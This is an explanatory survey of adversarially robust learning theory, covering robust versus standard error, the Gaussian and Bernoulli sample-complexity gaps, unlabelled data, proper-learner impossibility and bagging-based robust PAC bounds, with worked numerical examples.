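# Computational and sample-complexity barriers to adversarially robust learning

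## Robust error, imitation and Bayes mixtures: the basic terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Adversarially robust learning is the study of how to train classifiers whose answers stay correct when someone deliberately alters the inputs. Interest in the subject grew quickly in 2013 and 2014, when researchers noticed that neural networks that label ordinary photographs very well mislabel copies with changes no person would see. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

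The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). An image network correctly classifies a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. An attacker then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down, choosing for each pixel the direction that increases the network's error. The picture looks the same, but the network now classifies it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. According to the paper, this happens because these networks behave almost linearly, so many invisible changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

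Progress since then has been slow by the standards of AI. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision. One ordinary network in their study correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

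### Standard error and robust error

Those two percentages answer to two definitions of error. Suppose that inputs x come with correct labels y, and that the pairs (x, y) follow some probability distribution. The standard error of a classifier h is the probability that h is wrong on a random unaltered input:

standard error of h = P[ h(x) ≠ y ]

For the other definition one has to say what the adversary may do. A perturbation map U is a rule that gives, for each input x, the set U(x) of altered inputs the adversary may substitute for it. With images the usual U(x) is every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small radius. The robust error is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed alteration on which the classifier is wrong:

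robust error of h = P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ]

This is the definition in Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, and the field still uses it. If U(x) contains only x, robust error equals standard error. The classifier fails on x if it mislabels even one point in U(x), however rare such points are. The formula also requires the altered input to get the original's label, which is harmless for a picture of a panda with shifted pixels but less so in some other tasks.

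Standard error and robust error can differ even when the inputs are single numbers. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 from 0.5 upwards and label 0 below, and let h be the threshold classifier that follows exactly this rule. Its standard error is zero. If an adversary can shift any input by up to 0.1, it can move 0.45 to 0.52, where h predicts 1 although the correct label is still 0. It can move every input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold in the same way, so the robust error of h is 0.2. No other classifier has a lower robust error, because for each x between 0.3 and 0.5, the adversary can move both x (label 0) and x + 0.2 (label 1) to x + 0.1, where any prediction is wrong for one of the two.

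That floor disappears if no inputs fall near the middle. Suppose they are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 0.35 and from 0.65 to 1. A cut at 0.5 then has zero standard error and zero robust error. A cut at 0.36 also has zero standard error, but its robust error is about 13%, because the adversary can push every input between 0.26 and 0.35 across it. A learner that minimizes only standard error could therefore return either cut.

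### Learning from random examples

The usual theory of what a learner can achieve is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that followed. The learner knows a class of candidate classifiers and receives m labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. For every such distribution, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with error at most ε. The sample complexity is the number of examples this takes. In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero error. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires the learner's error to be within ε of the best member's. Robust PAC learning replaces standard error with robust error and is otherwise the same.

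For a finite class H and standard error, the count takes two lines. A classifier with error above ε gets through m random examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

m = (1/ε) · ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) )

examples suffice for a learner that outputs any candidate with no mistakes on the sample. With 1,001 possible cuts on the line, an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, that comes to 991 examples.

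Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

- Thresholds, with label 1 to the right of the cut, can label one point either way, but can never give the left of two points a 1 and the right a 0, so d = 1.
- Intervals, with label 1 inside, can label two points in all four ways, but can never label three points 1, 0, 1, so d = 2.

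For standard error, the VC dimension d determines the sample complexity up to constant factors, which is about (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that the same rate is achievable for robust error under every perturbation map, whereas the 2019 bounds could be exponential in d.

Their learner is improper, meaning that it may output a classifier outside the class it competes with, such as a majority vote of members. A proper learner must output a member of the class. For example, the majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 3, from 0 to 1, and from 2 to 3 gives label 1 on two separate stretches, which no single interval can do. In standard learning, the restriction to proper learners requires little extra data. In robust learning, it can make learning impossible. Montasser and colleagues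 built a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any amount of data.

The most obvious proper learner is robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM, which picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. On the line with the empty middle, RERM chooses a cut more than 0.1 above the highest example with label 0 and at least 0.1 below the lowest example with label 1. With plenty of data, the cut falls between roughly 0.45 and 0.55, which rules out the bad cut at 0.36.

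Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence so far, approximates RERM. At each step, an attack algorithm searches for a harmful alteration of each training input, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered inputs. In the 2014 paper, this cut a network's error on altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method is only approximate because the attack may miss the worst alteration, and the adjustments may stop well short of the best network. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is likewise only an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger attack may be found later.

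### Efficient algorithms, and what theorists have to assume

These sample counts don't limit the learner's running time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² rather than 2^n. The amounts of data and time needed can differ greatly. Servedio gives the example of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, where a learner needs only polynomially many examples to pick a good circuit, but the obvious method of trying every circuit takes exponential time. An efficient learner must also output a classifier that runs efficiently, because otherwise it could leave the slow computation to the classifier.

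Proofs that no efficient learner exists for some reasonable class must, for now, rest on an unproved assumption. If P equalled NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then finding a classifier that fits the sample would be easy for any reasonable class. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 28 November 2026) still described whether P equals NP as an open question. On the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results, with encryption among the things at stake. Rumours are no reason to drop the assumption, but it remains unproved.

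Many hardness results in learning use a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplication of two large primes is the familiar candidate: anyone can multiply them, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from a large enough product. The formal version, as in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), picks a random x, hands f(x) to an efficient algorithm A, and requires that

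P[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ]

shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the length of x, for every such A. The inverter need not find the original x; any input with the same output counts.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, as *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) notes, though most researchers believe they do. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes deriving them from P ≠ NP as a "holy grail" of the field. Much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, and according to *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) it is widely regarded as the weakest assumption that suffices.

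Pseudorandom functions can be built from one-way functions, and they exist only if one-way functions do. A secret key of n bits selects one function from a family of 2^n. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. An efficient algorithm without the key cannot distinguish it from a function whose values are chosen at random, even if the algorithm can query the function at any inputs it chooses.

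Valiant observed in 1984 that pseudorandom functions cannot be learned efficiently. An efficient learner that could predict them could also be used to distinguish them from truly random functions, which the definition rules out. The test would be to train the learner on examples from an unknown function and check its predictions on fresh inputs. Good predictions would indicate a pseudorandom function, while predictions no better than chance would indicate a truly random one, whose values on fresh inputs cannot be predicted. The obstacle is computation time rather than lack of data. With a 128-bit key, the formula for finite classes gives 9,172 examples for an error of 1% at 95% confidence, and a learner with unlimited time could try all 2^128 keys and keep one that fits.

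### Demonstrators, imitators and mixtures

In imitation learning, the demonstrator is the person or policy being copied, and the imitator is the learner that predicts or reproduces what the demonstrator would do, given everything that has happened so far. Imitation ranges from small cases like classification, where the demonstrator is whoever supplies the labels, to large ones like a language model learning to continue human text.

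An imitator with unlimited computing power could proceed as follows. It starts, like the one in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, from a list of candidate demonstrators, possibly an infinite one, and gives each a prior weight, with the weights summing to 1. Each time the demonstrator acts, it multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate had given to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions:

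P(next action is a) = Σ (current weight of candidate ν) · (probability ν gives to a)

This predictor is a Bayes mixture. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two candidates, one that turns left 90% of the time and one that turns left half the time. It first predicts "left" with probability 0.7. After three left turns in a row, the first candidate's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.85, and the predicted probability of "left" rises to about 0.84.

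The Solomonoff mixture uses the broadest list, which contains every program. Each program's weight halves with every additional bit of length, so short programs count most. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this mixture as their model of an ideal imitator in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. No computer can run it, because no algorithm can decide in general which programs ever finish, but it is still useful as a standard of comparison. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it is the formal optimum for prediction with unlimited computation, and they cite evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it.

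The quality of the approximation matters for safety proposals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a network to approximate a Bayesian posterior (in effect, the mixture's updated weights) and using its predictions of harm as a guardrail on other systems. The paper acknowledges that compute limits the approximation and that a network's quick answers can be brittle on inputs unlike its training data. A Bayes mixture has guarantees that hold for every sequence of inputs, including one an adversary picks, provided the true demonstrator is on its list, but a network trained on typical inputs has no such guarantees. Do the known barriers to robust learning show that training can never close this gap?

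### Four explanations of adversarial vulnerability

The answer depends on why networks fail in the first place. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four mutually exclusive possibilities:

1. There is no robust classifier to be found.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but the computation is intractable.
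4. An efficient method exists and nobody has hit on it yet.

The line with inputs throughout the middle is an example of the first case. The best argument that real images are not is that people classify them with few errors and are not fooled by the alterations that fool networks. Fawzi and colleagues had argued that they are. Their theorem assumes that a smooth function turns random Gaussian noise into images, and it shows that every classifier is then fragile to small changes in the noise. Bubeck and colleagues reply that the function may have to be very steep to fit real images, and that with a steeper function the theorem may need larger changes to the image to fool a classifier.

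In 2018 a theorem supported the second explanation for one particular Gaussian task. Bubeck and colleagues argued against that explanation in general and constructed a task where the third holds for a broad family of algorithms. People who build defences hope the fourth is right, but their prospects looked poor at the time. The best defence correctly classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images under very small alterations, while ordinary networks correctly classified more than 95% of unaltered ones.

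The first explanation does not apply to imitation, because the demonstrator's own policy predicts the demonstrator correctly on every input, altered or not. The second is much weaker wherever a Bayes mixture would do well on the same data. The third and fourth remain, and the dispute between them is about computation.

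## The extra data that robustness needs on a Gaussian task

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, devised the Gaussian task that supported the second explanation. On this task, low robust error requires more training data than low standard error, and the gap grows with the number of dimensions. Most work on defences at the time assumed that enough data for low standard error was also enough for low robust error.

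### Two Gaussian classes

An input x is a list of d numbers. Somewhere in the background there is a fixed vector θ, unknown to the learner, whose length is √d, so that its entries are typically about 1 in size. A fair coin decides whether the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is then

x = y·θ + σ·g

where g is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. One class is therefore a round cloud centred on θ and the other is the same cloud centred on −θ. The adversary may move every coordinate of x by up to ε, in either direction. (In this section ε is the adversary's reach, and the target error is always 1%.)

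The noise level σ is of order d^(1/4), which in high dimensions is far larger than the entries of θ. Each coordinate alone carries little information about the label, so a classifier has to combine many of them. Schmidt and colleagues proved the following in this regime.

- One example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector w = y·x, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x.
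- For a robust error of at most 1%, the learner can average y·x over n examples, where n is a constant times ε²√d. This holds for ε up to 1/4. If ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is again enough.
- If n is below a smaller constant times ε²√d / log d, every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. Here θ is itself drawn at random from a Gaussian.

With too little data, no learner does noticeably better than a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1, which has a robust error of exactly 1/2.

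### Where the square root of d comes from

Take any weight vector w and look at the score y·(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. On a clean input the score averages w·θ, and the noise in the input makes it vary around that average with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. An adversary who knows w pushes each coordinate in whichever direction hurts, and so lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Hence

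robust error of w = Q( (w·θ − ε·Σ|w_i|) / (σ·‖w‖) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error.

The averaged weight vector equals θ plus Gaussian noise of size σ/√n in every coordinate. That noise affects the terms of the formula very differently. In w·θ it is as often positive as negative and nearly cancels, which leaves about d. In Σ|w_i| nothing cancels. When the noise is much larger than the entries of θ, each weight has an average absolute value of about 0.8·σ/√n, so the adversary lowers the score by about 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n. For the classifier to survive, this must be less than d, which means

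n > 0.64·ε²σ²

and with σ² of order √d, the number of examples needed is of order ε²√d.

The standard error does not have this problem. With one example, ‖w‖ is about σ√d, so the average score is d/(σ²√d) = √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. This ratio stays constant as d grows if σ grows like d^(1/4). Random noise in a fresh input is independent of the errors in w, so its effects mostly cancel over many coordinates, whereas the adversary aligns its perturbation with all of the errors at once.

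### A worked example

Let d = 10^8, let θ be all ones (which the learner doesn't know), and let σ = 30 and ε = 1/4. After one example, the score on a clean input averages 10^8 with a standard deviation of about 9 million. The average is 11 standard deviations above zero, so the error rate on clean inputs is below one in 10^28. But the weights have an average absolute value of about 24, so an adversary who can shift each coordinate by ε can lower the score by 6 × 10^8, six times its average, and cause practically every input to be misclassified.

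Setting w = θ gives a robust classifier, because the adversary removes only a quarter of the average score and the remainder is 250 standard deviations above zero. The table shows how the averaging learner approaches this classifier.

| Examples | Adversary's reduction, as a share of the average score | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 190% | practically 100% |
| 30 | 111% | practically 100% |
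| 37 | 100.4% | about 60% |
| 40 | 96.7% | about 1.2% |
| 41 | 95.6% | about 0.1% |

So this learner needs about 40 examples, although one was more than enough for clean inputs. The rough formula 0.64·ε²σ² gives 36, close to where the share passes 100%. The change is abrupt because all inputs have nearly the same score in so many dimensions and therefore become safe at nearly the same sample size. But if the adversary's reach is at most about 0.033, a single example is enough to bring the robust error below 1%.

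Forty examples is a small number, but it grows. With d = 10^12 and σ = 300, clean inputs are exactly as easy to classify as before, and one example is still enough. The averaging learner now needs about 3,800 examples to achieve low robust error.

This learner is the same plain average one would use for clean inputs, and more data alone makes it robust.

### Why every learner pays

A cleverer method might do better than averaging, but the third theorem limits how much better. Its proof is short enough to follow in full.

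Suppose θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, its posterior distribution is also Gaussian, and the posterior mean m is the average of the y·x multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Given the training data, a new input with label y = ±1 is Gaussian with mean ym and the same spread for both labels. If the adversary subtracts ym from each input, both classes become the same Gaussian centred at zero. The altered input then carries no information about its label, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

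The adversary may do this only if no entry of m is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), or roughly √n/σ. The largest of d such entries is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), and it has to fit within ε too. This is where the log d comes from. With some slack for safety, the condition in the paper is

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d)

The adversary alters every input in a class by the same fixed vector. This vector depends on the training data but not on the classifier or the particular input, so the adversary is much weaker than the definition of robust error allows. The same vector works against every classifier trained on that data, which Schmidt and colleagues connect with the familiar observation that an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools others. The argument also applies without an attacker, when the class means shift by up to ε between training and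 use.

The proof does not depend on the learner's computing power. Even a learner that updates perfectly on the data, such as a Bayes mixture over all possible values of θ, has only the posterior centred on m, and the adversary defeats it too. So if an efficient imitator and an ideal mixture see the same examples, this kind of data shortage cannot explain a gap between them.

The lower bound is looser than "up to a log factor" may suggest. With the numbers of the worked example (and θ random instead of all ones), the exact form of the bound rules out learning from one example but rules out almost nothing for two or more. For d = 10^12 and σ = 300, it rules out an average robust error of 1% with fewer than about 115 examples, while averaging needs 3,800. The number of examples required does grow with √d, but a better learner than averaging might need far fewer at any particular d.

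The bound is also an average over all the values θ might take. A learner with prior information about θ can beat it, and one built for the case where θ is all ones needs no data. Schmidt and colleagues mention that learners might avoid the bound on real images by using such prior information, or because real images are less noisy than the model. They think building more prior knowledge into networks might make them more robust, although the usual practice is to build in little.

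Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies how much a learner can pick up from related tasks, using a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind language models. The model is first trained adversarially on many Gaussian tasks, then given a new task only as a handful of clean labelled examples in its input, with no further training. The tasks share the same mean and spread, apart from a random rotation, so the model can learn everything except the directions in advance. With enough training tasks and enough examples, its robust error approaches the lowest that any classifier could have. However, coming within the same fixed distance of the best possible error still requires on the order of √d examples for robust error, compared with one for standard error. The gap is not specific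 to one kind of attack, since Kumano limits the total length of the alteration, while Schmidt and colleagues limit each coordinate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap to a more general family of Gaussian models than the original.

All of these results compare robust learning with a standard task that is extremely easy. Learning a linear classifier in d dimensions can require on the order of d examples when the distribution is unfavourable, and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robustness raises this worst-case number by at most a constant factor.

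### When rounding removes the cost

Schmidt and colleagues also studied the Bernoulli model, a very similar-looking task that behaves quite differently. Every coordinate of θ and of the input x is now +1 or −1. Each x_i equals y·θ_i with probability 1/2 + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise. One example still gives a standard error of 1% when the bias τ is as small as a constant times d^(−1/4). With d = 10^8, it is enough for each x_i to equal y·θ_i 51.2% of the time.

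A linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d / log d examples to get a robust error clearly below 1/2. The values of ε that matter here are of order d^(−1/4), so this bound is about √d up to the log factor, as in the Gaussian case. More data helps only against small attacks, because once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even one built with full knowledge of θ. In the example with 51.2% agreement, this threshold is an ε of about 0.037.

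The extra data becomes unnecessary if each coordinate is rounded before classification, to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 if it is negative. An adversary who can move coordinates by less than 1 cannot change a sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. It withstands attacks up to 27 times larger than those that defeat all linear classifiers.

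Rounding works because each coordinate of a genuine input takes one of only two widely separated values. Gaussian coordinates can take any real value, so an altered coordinate looks like any other. The two-valued model imitates MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding reduced the data needed there too. The two tasks are equally easy for standard error, so the amount of data needed for standard learning is a poor guide to the amount needed for robust learning.

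### Unlabelled data can fill most of the gap

The Gaussian lower bound counts labelled examples. Inputs without labels are usually much cheaper, and in 2019 several groups independently asked whether they would do instead. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from a simple observation. If a classifier h is wrong on some altered version of x, then either it was already wrong on x, or the alteration changed its answer. So

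robust error of h ≤ standard error of h + P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ]

The last term measures how stable the answers are, and no labels are needed to estimate it.

They proved that, on the Gaussian task with ε up to 1/2, one labelled example is enough if the learner also has on the order of d unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs form two clouds on opposite sides of the origin, so they spread out most along the line through θ and −θ. In the worked example, the variance along that line is about 10^8, compared with 900 in any perpendicular direction. The learner finds the direction of greatest spread, then uses the labelled example to determine which end is positive.

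The self-training method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) needs far fewer unlabelled inputs. The learner trains a first classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains again on those. For the Gaussian task, it needs only enough labels to reach a modest standard error, and the number of unlabelled inputs is again proportional to ε²σ². The constant in the guarantee is 72 times larger than the one for labelled data. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion, that unlabelled inputs can replace labelled ones up to constant factors.

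In the worked example, self-training does better than these guarantees. The classifier trained on a single labelled example mislabels only one clean input in 10^28, so it can label 41 new inputs with practically no risk of a mistake. Averaging these newly labelled inputs works as well as averaging 41 labelled examples, and gives a robust error of about 0.1% from just one original label.

The unlabelled inputs have to come from the task itself, though. Carmon and colleagues considered a mixture in which only a fraction of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task and the rest are pure noise. If that fraction is one tenth, their analysis requires ten times as many relevant inputs as before, and so a hundred times as many inputs in total.

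Unlabelled data also clearly helped on real images, though less completely. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set, and accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. Adversarial training was essential, since ordinary self-training on the same pictures gave 0%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images. Restoring the true labels improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

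Unlabelled data helped less in experiments by Zhai and colleagues, which used fewer labels. With 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 37.5%. Adding the other 40,000 images without labels raised this to 42.5%, while adding them with labels raised it to 50.0%. Unlabelled data thus gave about 40% of the improvement that labelled data gave, and only about 15% when 5,000 images were labelled. A likely reason is that the labels a classifier assigns to the extra images are only as accurate as the classifier itself. The network trained on 10,000 images classified about 74% of clean test images correctly, whereas the first classifier in the Gaussian task is nearly perfect.

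### More data can first widen the gap on clean inputs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that this drop need not shrink steadily as training data increase. They compare an adversarially trained model with a normally trained one on clean inputs, again in the Gaussian and Bernoulli data models. They measure performance by the linear loss, which is minus the score y·(w·x), and cap the size of each weight.

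With this loss, the standard learner averages y·x and sets each weight to its maximum size, with the sign of the average in that coordinate. The robust learner does the same, except that it sets a weight to zero if the average is smaller in magnitude than ε, because the adversary could take away more than the coordinate contributes. When data are scarce, the averages are mostly noise and mostly large, so the robust learner discards few coordinates and the two models nearly agree. As data accumulate, the averages shrink towards their true values. For a while, more of them fall below ε, so the robust learner discards more useful coordinates and the gap widens. If the true values are above ε, the averages eventually settle above ε too, and the gap closes.

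If ε is larger than every true value, the gap never stops growing but approaches a fixed limit. In that case, though, the adversary can move the two class means to the same point, so no robust classifier exists, however much data is used.

In the worked example, the theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that the gap grows until at least 1,350 examples, even though the averaging learner is already robust at 41. The two results are compatible because the linear loss keeps falling as scores rise on inputs that are already labeled correctly. Over that whole range, both models label practically every clean input correctly, and the gap widens without either making more mistakes.

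More data can also make a robust model worse on clean inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the robust model's own loss on these inputs. As data is added, the loss falls steadily if the adversary is weak, can fall, rise and fall again if it is medium, and eventually only rises if it is strong. They also built a small two-dimensional task in which they count mistakes instead of using the linear loss. When the allowed alterations are large in this task, every addition of data makes the adversarially trained classifier worse on clean inputs.

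## The data robustness needs when nothing is assumed about the distribution

On the Gaussian task, the learner knows in advance that its data form two round clouds, and the amount of extra data that robustness requires depends on that shape. PAC learning makes no such assumption. The proof that robustness then raises the number of examples by at most a constant factor took until 2026, partly because the most natural learner, RERM, can fail completely. (Here d is again the VC dimension of a class, and ε is the target error, no longer the adversary's reach.)

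### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the learner has a list of N classifiers, at least one of which has zero robust error. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the sample bound for finite classes under standard error also holds for robust error. For any perturbation sets, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for RERM to succeed with probability 1 − δ. If the best classifier on the list has robust error a > 0, getting within b of that error takes on the order of (a + b)/b² · ln N examples.

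This argument assumes the learner has unlimited computing time. RERM may have to check all N candidates, searching perturbation sets for a mistake each time. But the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, which is why Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a lack of data explains adversarial examples.

Real tasks rarely come with a finite list of possible distributions, so Bubeck and colleagues cover the possibilities with finitely many representatives. Compared with the true distribution, a representative may put a small share of the probability somewhere else entirely and shift the rest a short distance. That distance is subtracted from the robustness guarantee, so the learned classifier withstands slightly smaller alterations than the best one does. The number of representatives stays manageable if a neural network with bounded weights can generate close imitations of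 the inputs in each class.

That is still an assumption about the distribution. For arbitrary distributions and infinite classes, learning theory normally relies on the VC dimension, but this approach has problems when applied to robust error.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

The class that Montasser and colleagues built to make proper learners fail consists of classifiers that are right almost everywhere. A small version of it uses 300 inputs, far enough apart that their perturbation sets, which are balls around them, do not overlap. Every classifier in the class gives label 1 everywhere except at 100 isolated points, its flaws, where it gives label 0. Each flaw lies in the perturbation set of a different input, but never at the input itself. The class contains one classifier for each choice of 100 of the 300 inputs, about 4 × 10^81 in all, and no two classifiers share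 a flaw.

The VC dimension of this class is 1. To label two points in every possible way, the class would need one classifier that labels both 0 and another that labels only one of them 0. If the two points are flaws of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are flaws of different classifiers, no classifier labels both 0. A point that is not a flaw of any classifier is always labeled 1, so it cannot be one of the two.

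Let the data be spread evenly over 200 of the 300 inputs, all with the correct label 1. The learner does not know which 200. The classifier in the class with its flaws near the other 100 inputs has zero robust error. After 100 random examples, the learner has seen about 79 different inputs, since some come up more than once. A proper learner must return a classifier with 100 flaws. It can choose one whose flaws are all near the 221 inputs it has not seen, but 121 of those are among the 200, and the data don't show which. On average, about 55 flaws fall near those 121 inputs, so the robust error is about 27%.

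Here RERM returns a classifier with no robust errors on the training set but a robust error of about 27% on fresh inputs. In ordinary learning, a low VC dimension protects against such overfitting. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (em/d)^d different patterns of mistakes on m examples, so with enough data a bad classifier is unlikely to make no training mistakes by chance. This limit does not apply to robust mistakes. On the 300 inputs, the class produces every possible pattern of 100 robust mistakes, even though its VC dimension is only 1.

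In the small version, RERM can succeed with more data. By the formula for finite lists, about 19,100 examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. But when the same construction has 3m inputs, every proper learner that sees only m examples has an expected robust error of at least 1/4 on at least one distribution. Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into a single class, and make each classifier useless on the other sizes by having it label all their inputs 0. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no amount of data is enough for a proper learner to learn it robustly.

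An improper learner can solve the small version by taking a majority vote of any three different members. No two members share a flaw, so the vote gives label 1 everywhere and has zero robust error on all of these distributions.

Classifiers with isolated single-point flaws are an artificial example, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any particular class of neural networks has the same problem.

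### The 2019 learner and the dual VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues also proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension under every perturbation map. Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the training set that has on the order of d examples. It then uses boosting, which picks classifiers one after another, each time concentrating on the inputs that the earlier picks got wrong. The majority vote of the chosen classifiers is correct on every allowed alteration of every training input. Finally, the learner reduces the vote to a few classifiers.

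The guarantee holds because little data determines the final vote. If a classifier can be reconstructed from a small part of the training set and is right on all the other examples, its accuracy is probably not due to chance. So the fewer classifiers the final vote needs, the less data the learner needs.

The number needed depends on the dual VC dimension, d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class such that, for every way of dividing the set into a first and a second group, some input gets a 1 from every classifier in the first group and a 0 from every classifier in the second.

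- For two thresholds, an input can lie below both cuts, between them or above both. No input gets a 1 from the higher cut and a 0 from the lower one, so d* = 1.
- Two overlapping intervals can disagree in all four ways. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, too few for all eight combinations because the two outermost pieces both lie outside every interval. So d* = 2.

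In both cases d* equals d, as it does for linear classifiers. In general, though, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. The 2019 bound on the number of examples is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, so it is exponential in d for some classes. With d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the bound for a robust error of 1% is about 30 million examples, times an unspecified constant. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on d could be made linear, and suggested looking at bagging, an old and much simpler way of building a majority vote.

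### Bagging needs no more data than ordinary learning

Bagging trains the same method on many random subsamples of the training set and lets the resulting classifiers vote. In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that bagging with RERM needs only on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same independently in September, using a different kind of subsample. No learner can do better by more than a constant factor on every perturbation map, because one possible map allows no alterations at all, and ordinary learning already needs this many examples.

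Montasser draws each subsample with replacement, so an example can appear in it several times. Hanneke and Shaeiri toss a fair coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. AI models contributed to both papers. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit the main ideas to a long exchange among themselves, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

In the agnostic setting, where every member of the class may have some robust error, Hanneke and Shaeiri use on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to get within ε of the best member's robust error, again the same as in ordinary learning. A simple majority vote is too crude here, so their learner uses held-out examples to decide what share of the votes an input needs to get label 1. Montasser's bound for this setting has additional logarithmic factors.

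Even where a single RERM works, the vote can have a better guarantee. Montasser credits Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour with showing that if no perturbation set has more than k members, one RERM needs at most on the order of d·log(k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so if an adversary may raise or lower each by up to 8 steps, k can be as large as 17^3072, which has a natural logarithm of about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that for some classes, every proper learner needs a number of examples that includes a factor of order log k, which bagging avoids.

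### Why the vote makes so few mistakes

In a short proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri start with m examples on which some member of the class makes no robust mistakes. They run RERM once on each of the 2^m subsets of these examples. Each resulting classifier makes no robust mistakes on its own subset, but may make some on the remaining examples. All 2^m classifiers then vote on each new input.

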